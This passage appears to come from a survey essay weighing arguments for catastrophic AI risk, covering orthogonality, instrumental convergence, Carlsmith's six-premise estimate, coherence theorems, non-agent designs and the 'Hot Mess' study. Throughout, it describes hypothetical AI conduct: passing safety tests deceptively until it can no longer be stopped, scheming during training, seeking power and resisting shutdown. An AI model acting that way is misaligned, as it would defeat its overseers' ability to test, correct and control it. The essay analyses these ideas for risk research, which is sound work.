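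Häggström also argues that an agent which gave up paperclips simply because it found a worthier goal never had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal. It also relies on the argument for goal preservation that Southan and colleagues dispute in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. The reply works for an agent that ranks all outcomes by its present goal. It doesn't show that every superintelligence would be such an agent, so Müller and Cannon's question is still fair to ask about any particular design.

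They concluded only that they hadn't found a sound argument for existential risk. They allowed that one might exist, and they thought that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. In the online discussion, they also accepted that the first premise might not need to be so strong. An argument for risk needs only the claim that a superintelligence could escape human control, and many people who worry about AI would claim no more than that.

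### Would knowing what is right be enough?

Müller and Cannon asked whether a machine could have moral insight but no moral motivation. Some moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths, think it couldn't. The essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a mind vastly smarter than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would then pursue pleasure. The essay takes the objections seriously enough to put the probability of orthogonality at around 50%.

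Moral realism alone wouldn't ensure that a superintelligence acts morally. As Häggström points out, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and discovering them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Moral realism and internalism are each fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, while 45% favoured the opposite view. But these figures don't show how many specialists hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

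Dung mainly argues that even a strong form of internalism would not rule out a dangerous superintelligence. Internalism of this kind holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Suppose a professor writes excellent papers on ethics and gives wise moral advice, but is completely unmoved by any of it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing to be wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

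This is convincing against internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgement. A moral realist could make the stronger claim that understanding goodness would change the desires of any mind. Arbital accepts that orthogonality contradicts this claim. But the claim would protect us only if a machine without that understanding were also worse at something it needed in order to be dangerous. It's hard to see what that would be if the machine could already predict everything people say and do about morality.

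According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton's evidence comes partly from cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, systems that became superintelligent would tend to become moral too, though not necessarily. Dung replies that this concerns moral abilities, while orthogonality concerns goals. That reply seems hasty, because if responding to someone's pain includes caring about it, Railton's hypothesis is about goals as well, and only evidence about how machines learn can settle it.

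Dung does have some evidence of this kind from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score highly under a rule its designers chose. Developers can train systems to excel under almost any such rule, including badly chosen ones. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to circle forever, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether almost any scoring rule could also produce skill at a wide range of real-world tasks.

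Even a superintelligence that followed objective morality might not spare us. Häggström recalls a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book in which objective morality requires maximising pleasure. The superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to rearrange all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would leave us the Milky Way.

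Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero. He also discusses an intermediate possibility that Armstrong suggested to him, in which goals might change under reflection and settle at one of several end points. Designers would then have less freedom than orthogonality implies, but they would still need to start a machine off with a goal that led to a good end point.

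### Granting orthogonality but not convergence

Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could have any goal, and attacks the step from there to danger. In Sharadin's reconstruction, Bostrom argues as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligence's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes them.
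3. So almost any superintelligence has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and rejects the second. On the natural reading of "promotes", an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this needs a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it can't make him more likely to get the job than doing nothing would. Comparing an action with not doing it fails too. Suppose Artie will get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but he would be just as likely to get it if he didn't.

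Sharadin's solution is to compare specific alternatives. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G | A) > P(G | B).

The second premise now needs an alternative to compare with acquiring extreme levels of resources. If the alternative is acquiring none, the premise is plausible, but it isn't frightening, because an agent will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin compares this to the claim that Brett, almost whatever he wants, has reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. That's true, but nobody needs to avoid Brett unless he has nothing else to eat. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, the conclusion would be frightening, but the premise is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

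Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If you want to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain improves the fit, but getting richer doesn't. This view blocks Bostrom's argument, but it also excludes obvious means to a goal, such as taking the bus to the beach, which doesn't increase the number of grains you have counted either. Sharadin notes that defenders of the view usually combine it with one based on probability, which again requires comparing alternatives.

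The point about alternatives is good, and it applies however one defines "promotes". An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the best of all its options, so it won't choose a dangerous option just because that option is better than doing nothing.

Goals without a natural stopping point, such as computing digits of pi, are harder for Sharadin's argument to handle, because more resources would always be useful. Sharadin replies that even if having extreme resources would be useful, trying to get them is more difficult and can fail more disastrously. Suppose the pi machine can safely acquire enough computers to produce 200 million digits, or try for enough to produce a billion, with no digits at all if it fails. Trying for the billion is better on average only if its chance of success is above 20%. This reply is therefore much less reassuring about a superintelligence that would probably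 succeed than about a machine that would probably fail.

Sharadin also replies that Bostrom would have to show that a large share of superintelligences will have goals of this kind. The orthogonality thesis isn't enough to show this, because it establishes only that such goals are possible. Gallow investigates what follows if we sample an agent's desires at random, but people don't choose their machines' goals at random.

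## What premises does the whole case need?

The case that superintelligence is dangerous needs more premises than the orthogonality and convergence theses. Three well-known versions of the argument add different premises, and their conclusions differ greatly in strength.

### Three versions of the argument

The shortest version, in Bostrom's 2014 book, combines the two theses with the premise that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage. Betz (2017) lays out the argument formally in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and adds the premise that a superintelligence would have the means to control any resources on earth. That premise needs its own support, because a superintelligence could be ahead of other machines without having power over the world.

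Bostrom also uses convergence to answer the objection that engineers would test a machine before releasing it. A machine with a goal its testers would reject has reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Behaving well under test is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, and a sufficiently strategic machine would pass the tests whether or not it was safe.

The most detailed version is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021. It is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means having a reasonably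 accurate picture of the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. An APS system needn't be a superintelligence, because it may surpass us at only a few of the tasks that confer power.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, to which Thorstad gives convenient labels. By 2070:

- Possibility: it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
- Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
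- Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
- Power-Seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
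- Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* makes four claims about the technology: AI won't stop at human ability, a superintelligence will very probably be goal-oriented, it will very probably have the wrong goals, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI's staff wrote the essay independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from the same year, but the book's supplement on the If Anyone Builds It site argues similarly. The supplement adds that the machine would care about many strange things, and that keeping today's humans happy, alive and free wouldn't be the best way to get any of them.

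| What has to be true | Bostrom, 2014 | Carlsmith | MIRI | Rests on convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build very capable machines | One superintelligence arrives first | Possibility, Incentives | No ceiling at human ability | No |
| The machines pursue goals | Assumed | Part of the definition of an APS system | Long, difficult tasks require it | No |
| Their goals conflict with ours | They easily could, by the orthogonality thesis | Alignment Difficulty | Very likely, given how developers train AI | No |
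| They seek power | Convergence thesis | Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking | Almost any goal unrelated to humans gives reason to | Yes |
| They succeed | Decisive first-mover advantage | Disempowerment | Far better technology | Only for how hard they try |
| The result is catastrophic | They take resources we need | Catastrophe | Extinction | Partly |

Instrumental convergence matters most in MIRI's version of the case. MIRI thinks it is hopeless to guess what a superintelligence would ultimately want, but uses convergence to predict that it would want resources and control.

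Orthogonality isn't one of the six premises in Carlsmith's version, but it supports one of them, Catastrophe, because losing power to machines would matter less if intelligent machines all ended up wanting what is good. Carlsmith doubts that they would, and gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead.

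Only Bostrom's outline depends on one machine getting far ahead. Carlsmith counts the combined effect of many systems. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a group of superintelligences sharing power would be no safer than one, because once they had divided up the resources, they wouldn't want newcomers asking for a share. They would have the same reason as a single superintelligence to stop people from building more.

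MIRI's version may also have an unstated premise about speed. In an online discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected that the essay in effect assumes a very fast rise from roughly human ability to vastly greater ability. The critic thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if that rise took three years. A defender compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city, and argued that however slowly the dragon grows, people must at some point trust that what they learned when it was small will still hold once it can burn the city down.

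The critic accepted that this step carries some risk, but said that lessons often do carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. So the defender has to explain why an AI's ability to take over would make safety methods fail. One answer, which the critic took seriously, is that an AI already working against its makers would hide this until it could win. Slow progress doesn't remove the step, but it gives people more time to find out how dangerous it is.

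### How strong must the convergence claim be?

In Carlsmith's version, convergence connects ordinary misbehaviour with power-seeking. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The AI would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to help with its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

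Carlsmith's convergence hypothesis is that if an APS system plans in pursuit of flawed objectives, then by default it will also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, the grid AI might plan cleverly to favour one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power.

Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit helps to show how much defenders of the hypothesis have to establish. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, which illustrates Goal Realization. He also pursues it to some extent, as Goal Pursuit predicts, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek power over the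 whole world, partly, Thorstad thinks, because most people find the prospect unappealing.

If only Goal Realization is true, an AI might recognise that more computers would help it but leave them alone because it cares more about something else. If Goal Pursuit is also true, the AI might ask its operators for more computers, or even take a few without permission, and stop there. These two claims don't imply Disempowerment, which requires some AI to pursue its goals even if humanity permanently loses control as a result. Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit implies that AIs are likely to do this.

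In the bank-robbery example, Thorstad supposes that he would get away with it, and he still wouldn't do it because of his values. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on machines that lack such values or give them too little weight. In other cases, people may seek little power mainly because it is hard to get. Carlsmith observes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is a good reason not to infer too much from human behaviour about a machine that could gain power easily.

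The argument needs more than misalignment in the ordinary sense. As Thorstad points out, a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The machine must either care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or want something else so much that, by its own values, getting enough of it would outweigh everything people lost.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger than the case requires, though, because it covers a wide range of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise covers only some of the systems that people deploy. Suppose companies deploy 200 independently designed systems, each with a 1% chance of being willing to disempower humanity. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That isn't the chance of catastrophe, because the willing system might fail and the others might help to stop it.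 But the danger could remain even if most agents were harmless. The claim about a wide range of agents is still useful because it would let us predict how a machine will behave without knowing its goals.

How much certainty the argument needs also depends on its conclusion. Tarsney considers a version that concludes only that deploying a new agent with superhuman abilities would be risky unless developers could first be very confident that they had trained out any default tendency to seek power. That conclusion is much easier to support than MIRI's, which is that extinction is the expected outcome.

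### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. He puts Possibility at 65%, Incentives at 80%, Alignment Difficulty at 40%, Power-Seeking at 65%, Disempowerment at 40% and Catastrophe at 95%. The chance that all six are true is therefore

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

He has doubts about several premises. The Incentives premise might be false because collections of specialised programs could do most of the work that seems to require an APS system. He gives Alignment Difficulty a probability of only 40%, partly because a system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and because he expects testing to reveal many problems beforehand. He also notes that even $1 trillion of damage would be only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far short of disempowering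 everyone.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a May 2022 note, which gives no new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith warns readers to treat all these numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then revised it to about 4%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that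 figure was much too low.

Whether people will build these systems can't account for much of the disagreement. If we treat Possibility and Incentives as certain and leave the other figures alone, the total only rises from 5% to about 10%. The premises that rely on convergence, which according to Thorstad are Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, make a bigger difference. Raising both from 10% to 90% multiplies the total by 81, from about 0.2% to about 16%.

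That comparison probably exaggerates how much depends on convergence. Carlsmith estimates the probability of Power-Seeking on the assumption that Alignment Difficulty is true, and therefore that people will be tempted to deploy systems that would seek power. Someone who doubts convergence should mainly lower the probability of Alignment Difficulty. If only that probability changes, the total is about 12% when it is set at 90% and about 1.3% when it is set at 10%, a ninefold difference. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes this easier to follow by separating the claim that some AI systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power.

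### Does multiplying so many steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky has criticised arguments of this form under the name "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses three ways in which they can mislead.

People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking and Disempowerment each have an 80% chance of being true. Otherwise it is easy to control, and each has a 20% chance. Taken separately, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is

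0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26,

or 26%. Learning that one premise is true makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, which makes the others more likely too. The right figures to multiply are 50%, 68% and 76%. Carlsmith does try to use figures of this kind, and says that the chance of serious power-seeking goes up a lot once he assumes the earlier premises. It is hard to tell from outside whether he raised it enough.

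Using more premises can also lower the estimated probability by itself, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%, even if the extra six add almost nothing new. The product is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

Carlsmith replies that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events require many conditions, and finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also divides the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't distort his estimate, because he was deliberately keeping his figures consistent and says he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six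 premises.

A deeper objection concerns which outcome to break into steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's approach lowers risk estimates because it treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when we should ask what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this to Soares's concern that it may be more natural to think of many separate ways for things to go wrong. For example, if reaching safety requires four things, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of reaching it is only 24%.

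Carlsmith's restatement in terms of avoiding catastrophe doesn't answer this objection. It reverses his premises one at a time, so a world still counts as safe if any one of them fails. The objection doesn't show that the true risk is high, since the 70% figures need defending too. But it is worth trying both methods, because anyone who gets a 5% risk from one and a 76% risk from the other has to revise some of the numbers.

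How the case is structured also helps explain why estimates differ so much. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Reaching that total from six premises would require giving each more than 98% on average. The figure is easier to understand as a claim that most routes lead to catastrophe, which is how MIRI presents the situation.

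### Routes that don't need convergence

Even if convergence were false, AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. For example, an AI's final goal might be catastrophic in itself. Tarsney mentions the goal of converting all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Achieving this goal would kill us regardless of the AI's instrumental goals, because we are part of that matter.

An AI might also come to want power for its own sake. Carlsmith notes that this could happen if having power correlated with good performance during training. If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI resembling today's language models might simply like being larger or smarter. Gallow's objection that gathering resources can delay a goal, as with the machine that fetches milk, wouldn't apply to such an AI, because gathering them would be its goal.

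People could misuse an AI that is neither misaligned nor power-seeking. An AI that did exactly what its owners asked could help a small group seize a government or design a weapon, and making AI obedient would make this easier. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases where AI empowers the wrong people. Bales and colleagues also set misuse aside, though they stress that they don't consider it a smaller risk.

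Finally, people might lose control gradually by giving it away. Bales and colleagues point out that humans could voluntarily hand AI systems a lot of power because the systems do useful work. Armies might let them control drones, for instance. Each handover could be sensible by itself, and no AI would have to seek power. MIRI expects that shutting AI down will become more and more costly as the world economy comes to depend on it. Instrumental convergence might become relevant only later, when people tried to take the power back, because an AI with flawed goals could have reason to resist even if it had never sought power.

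## Must a superintelligence be a goal-directed agent?

Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that choose actions for their later effects. Consider a program that forecasts rain. More weather stations would make its forecasts more accurate. But if the program just computes the most probable weather from today's data and prints the answer, it never compares futures with more or fewer stations, so it won't try to get any. An agent whose goal was to make accurate forecasts for the next ten years would make that comparison. It could have reason to acquire weather stations and to stop people from switching it off.

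The case for danger therefore needs a reason to expect that superintelligences will be agents with long-run goals. One argument is that any other kind of system would make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Another is that people will find agents useful.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It has an apple and 99 pence, and it will pay a penny to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader makes three offers:

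1. The agent gives up the apple and a penny for a banana, leaving it with 98 pence.
2. It gives up the banana and a penny for a carrot, leaving it with 97 pence.
3. It gives up the carrot and a penny for an apple, leaving it with 96 pence.

The agent has its apple back and is 3 pence poorer. After 33 rounds, it has an apple and no money. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. An agent that ranked the carrot first, the banana second and the apple last would stop trading once it had the carrot.

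Avoiding cycles like this is not enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices among gambles fit that description if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
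- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the alternative is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, but not if C is likely enough.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) traces the coherence argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Its first premise is that someone could exploit any agent that violates one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Its other premises are that developers will work hard to make AI competent, competition will weed out weaker systems, and AI will help to improve its successors. The conclusion is that advanced AI will lose its exploitable preferences and behave as if it maximises expected utility.

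### What the theorems show

People who work on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a plan that is worse by its own standards than another available plan. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the cited theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about such choices. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem compares better and worse strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

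The remaining arguments for the axioms are money pumps, which rest on assumptions of their own. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson used them to defend the axioms in a 2022 book, but his arguments for three of the axioms assume the fourth, completeness, so Thornley concentrates on that one.

Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, but many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

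A trader might try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against your preferences, but together they cost you a dollar. Thornley answers that you can adopt a policy of never choosing something worse than an option you have already turned down. You would then refuse the egg alone, because you have already given up the egg and the dollar. If you know which trades are coming and can predict your own choices, this policy protects you from every such money pump and never makes you act against your preferences. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, offers a proof that the general claim is false.

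Preferential gaps matter for instrumental convergence because an agent could have one about its own survival. If it had a gap between shutting down today and shutting down next week, it might not prefer the delay when that meant giving up even a little of something else it values.

### What survives of the argument

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an AI will behave, but rejects the coherence argument for other reasons. One is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

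A bigger problem is that avoiding every possible money pump may not be worth the trouble. On a company board, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, yet boards in fiercely competitive industries still vote this way. To exploit them, someone would have to know their preferences and be able to offer the right trades. A swindler would find it easier to lie, and having consistent preferences doesn't protect a board from lies. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, and calculating expected utility over a detailed picture of the world can take an impossible amount of computation.

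Even if the argument succeeded, we could infer very little from it about what an AI will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that values exactly that behaviour. Bales shows that we can describe even the fruit trader as an expected-utility maximiser if we say that it values a banana more than an apple at the time of the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third.

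Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, that optimisation will push AI towards behaving more like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often or in which people could exploit it. To predict that it will seek power, we also need to know something about what it values. It might, for example, value winning as many chess games as possible, with no limit on when or where. The money pump gives no reason to expect goals like that, since a program that refuses every trade also loses nothing to the trader. Tarsney models artificial agents as expected-utility maximisers but is also sceptical that coherence arguments justify doing so.

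### The demand for agents

The argument from usefulness is much stronger. Tarsney leaves open whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

MIRI goes further and argues that long, difficult tasks require goal-oriented behaviour, meaning persistently steering the world towards a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish, for example, always plays to win but changes its plans immediately when something blocks them. A large engineering project also keeps producing surprises, so whoever finishes it has to keep finding new ways forward. MIRI thought ChatGPT's apparent lack of goals was connected to its poor performance on long projects. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* similarly argues that AI capable of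 new science, on projects equivalent to years of human work, will be goal-directed.

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. As of late 2026, agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is little doubt that people will build capable agents.

It is less clear that these agents will have goals that extend far beyond their tasks. Stockfish persistently tries to win, but it has never tried to get a faster computer, because it considers only chess moves. An agent that rewrites a company's software has far more options, some of which would give it more access or computing power. But if its only goal is for the new software to work, it has little use for power once the job is done. An agent told to keep a business profitable indefinitely would have more reason to seek power, and companies will probably want agents like that too.

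### Capable systems without long-run goals

Some researchers think people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building such agents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and then stops. Some services help to develop new ones, so AI can speed up AI research without any single machine rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, while people decide what to use them for. If a service's only goal is to finish today's translation, continuing to exist after today does little to further that goal.

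But long projects require someone to coordinate the services. People can do this, but they slow the work down. If an AI does it instead, the whole system may act like an agent even though none of its parts is one. Developers have already done something similar by building language models into agents.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions. Suppose it has two theories about a new drug. The first, with a probability of 70%, predicts a 10% chance that the drug is toxic. The second, with a probability of 30%, predicts a 60% chance. The system would put the overall chance of toxicity at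 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.

A Scientist AI could also act as a safeguard on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

Keeping a predictive system free of goals could be hard. People act on predictions, so if training rewarded the system for predictions that later came true, it might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action. Drexler and Bengio give good reasons to think that a superintelligence need not be an agent, but their proposals protect us only if people also choose not to build dangerous agents.

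### Do capable models fail coherently?

A capable agent might also be too erratic to pursue the wrong goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving AI models the same tasks over and over, usually 30 times each, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes follow almost no pattern.

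For example, suppose a model attempts a coding task 30 times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If all 30 attempts fail, the error is all bias, so error-incoherence is 0. If 15 fail, the average score is 0.5, bias² and variance are both 0.25, and error-incoherence is 50%. If only 3 fail, the average score is 0.9, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 90%.

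The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. All were current in summer 2025 but are far behind the best models of late 2026.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

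Errors became more consistent with model size when Qwen3 models answered easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as these models grew, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

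Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. In the coding example, the model with the highest error-incoherence is also the best at programming. A superintelligence that made only rare, random slips could have very high error-incoherence and still pursue a goal extremely well. RobertM adds that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions.

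*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning, because a long chain of reasoning may make more of the possible answers look plausible, whichever model is answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and remedies. In a reply to RobertM, someone who worked on the study accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

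The study also provides little evidence about wrong goals, because its tasks had clear right answers and the researchers didn't think the models had been trained toward the wrong objective. They worry that if models were, consistent pursuit of that objective would become the main kind of failure as they improved. A model with a hidden goal could also answer every question correctly. The results are good evidence that the models of 2025 became erratic on long tasks, but companies that sell agents have a strong incentive to fix that.

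### Does intelligence need many values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that no real intelligence could be devoted to a single goal, because the world offers far too many possible plans for any agent to examine. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Animals cope because their values direct their attention. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous. Animals have many such values, which often conflict and keep one another from going to extremes.

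Heylighen argues that language models have picked up a similar mixture of values from human writing, so a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never suggest using people as raw material. He thinks forcing the model to care only about paperclips would remove the values it uses to judge what is relevant. It would then have to search through an endless list of possible obstacles to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots, and could never eliminate them all.

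The argument about computation would also rule out Stockfish, which has one goal and plays chess far better than any human. Stockfish avoids examining 10⁸⁸ sequences by using approximate rules to judge which positions are promising. Heylighen could reply that chess is much simpler than the real world, where the most capable systems so far are language models trained on human writing. But an agent doesn't have to list every obstacle to see that money or a backup copy would help with many of them, and convergent instrumental goals are useful partly because they save it from having to plan for each one.

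Heylighen has a better point about restraint. An agent that also cares about people may reject the best plan for making paperclips, just as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank. Whether AI systems will care enough about people depends on their training. Having many values isn't enough, because most may still be easier to satisfy with more power. A commenter on RobertM's post observed that Google is less coherent but far more capable than it was with fewer than ten employees. Its many projects compete with one another, and nearly all could use a bigger budget.

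## Would training produce goals that conflict with ours?

The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. Whether it would have them depends on how people build it. AI developers train a system by giving it examples or tasks and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its score. This process produces whatever goals the system has.

### Counting possible goals

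One reason to expect bad goals is that there are so many of them. Carlsmith made a version of this argument in a report on "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A schemer could score well with almost any goal that extends beyond its training, because behaving well now will help it later, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

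Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 sums of two numbers below 10,000 learned to do sums it had never seen. There are 100 million sums of this kind, and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost every function that gets the 992 training sums right gives arbitrary answers to the others. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would get a new sum right about once in 19,999 attempts.

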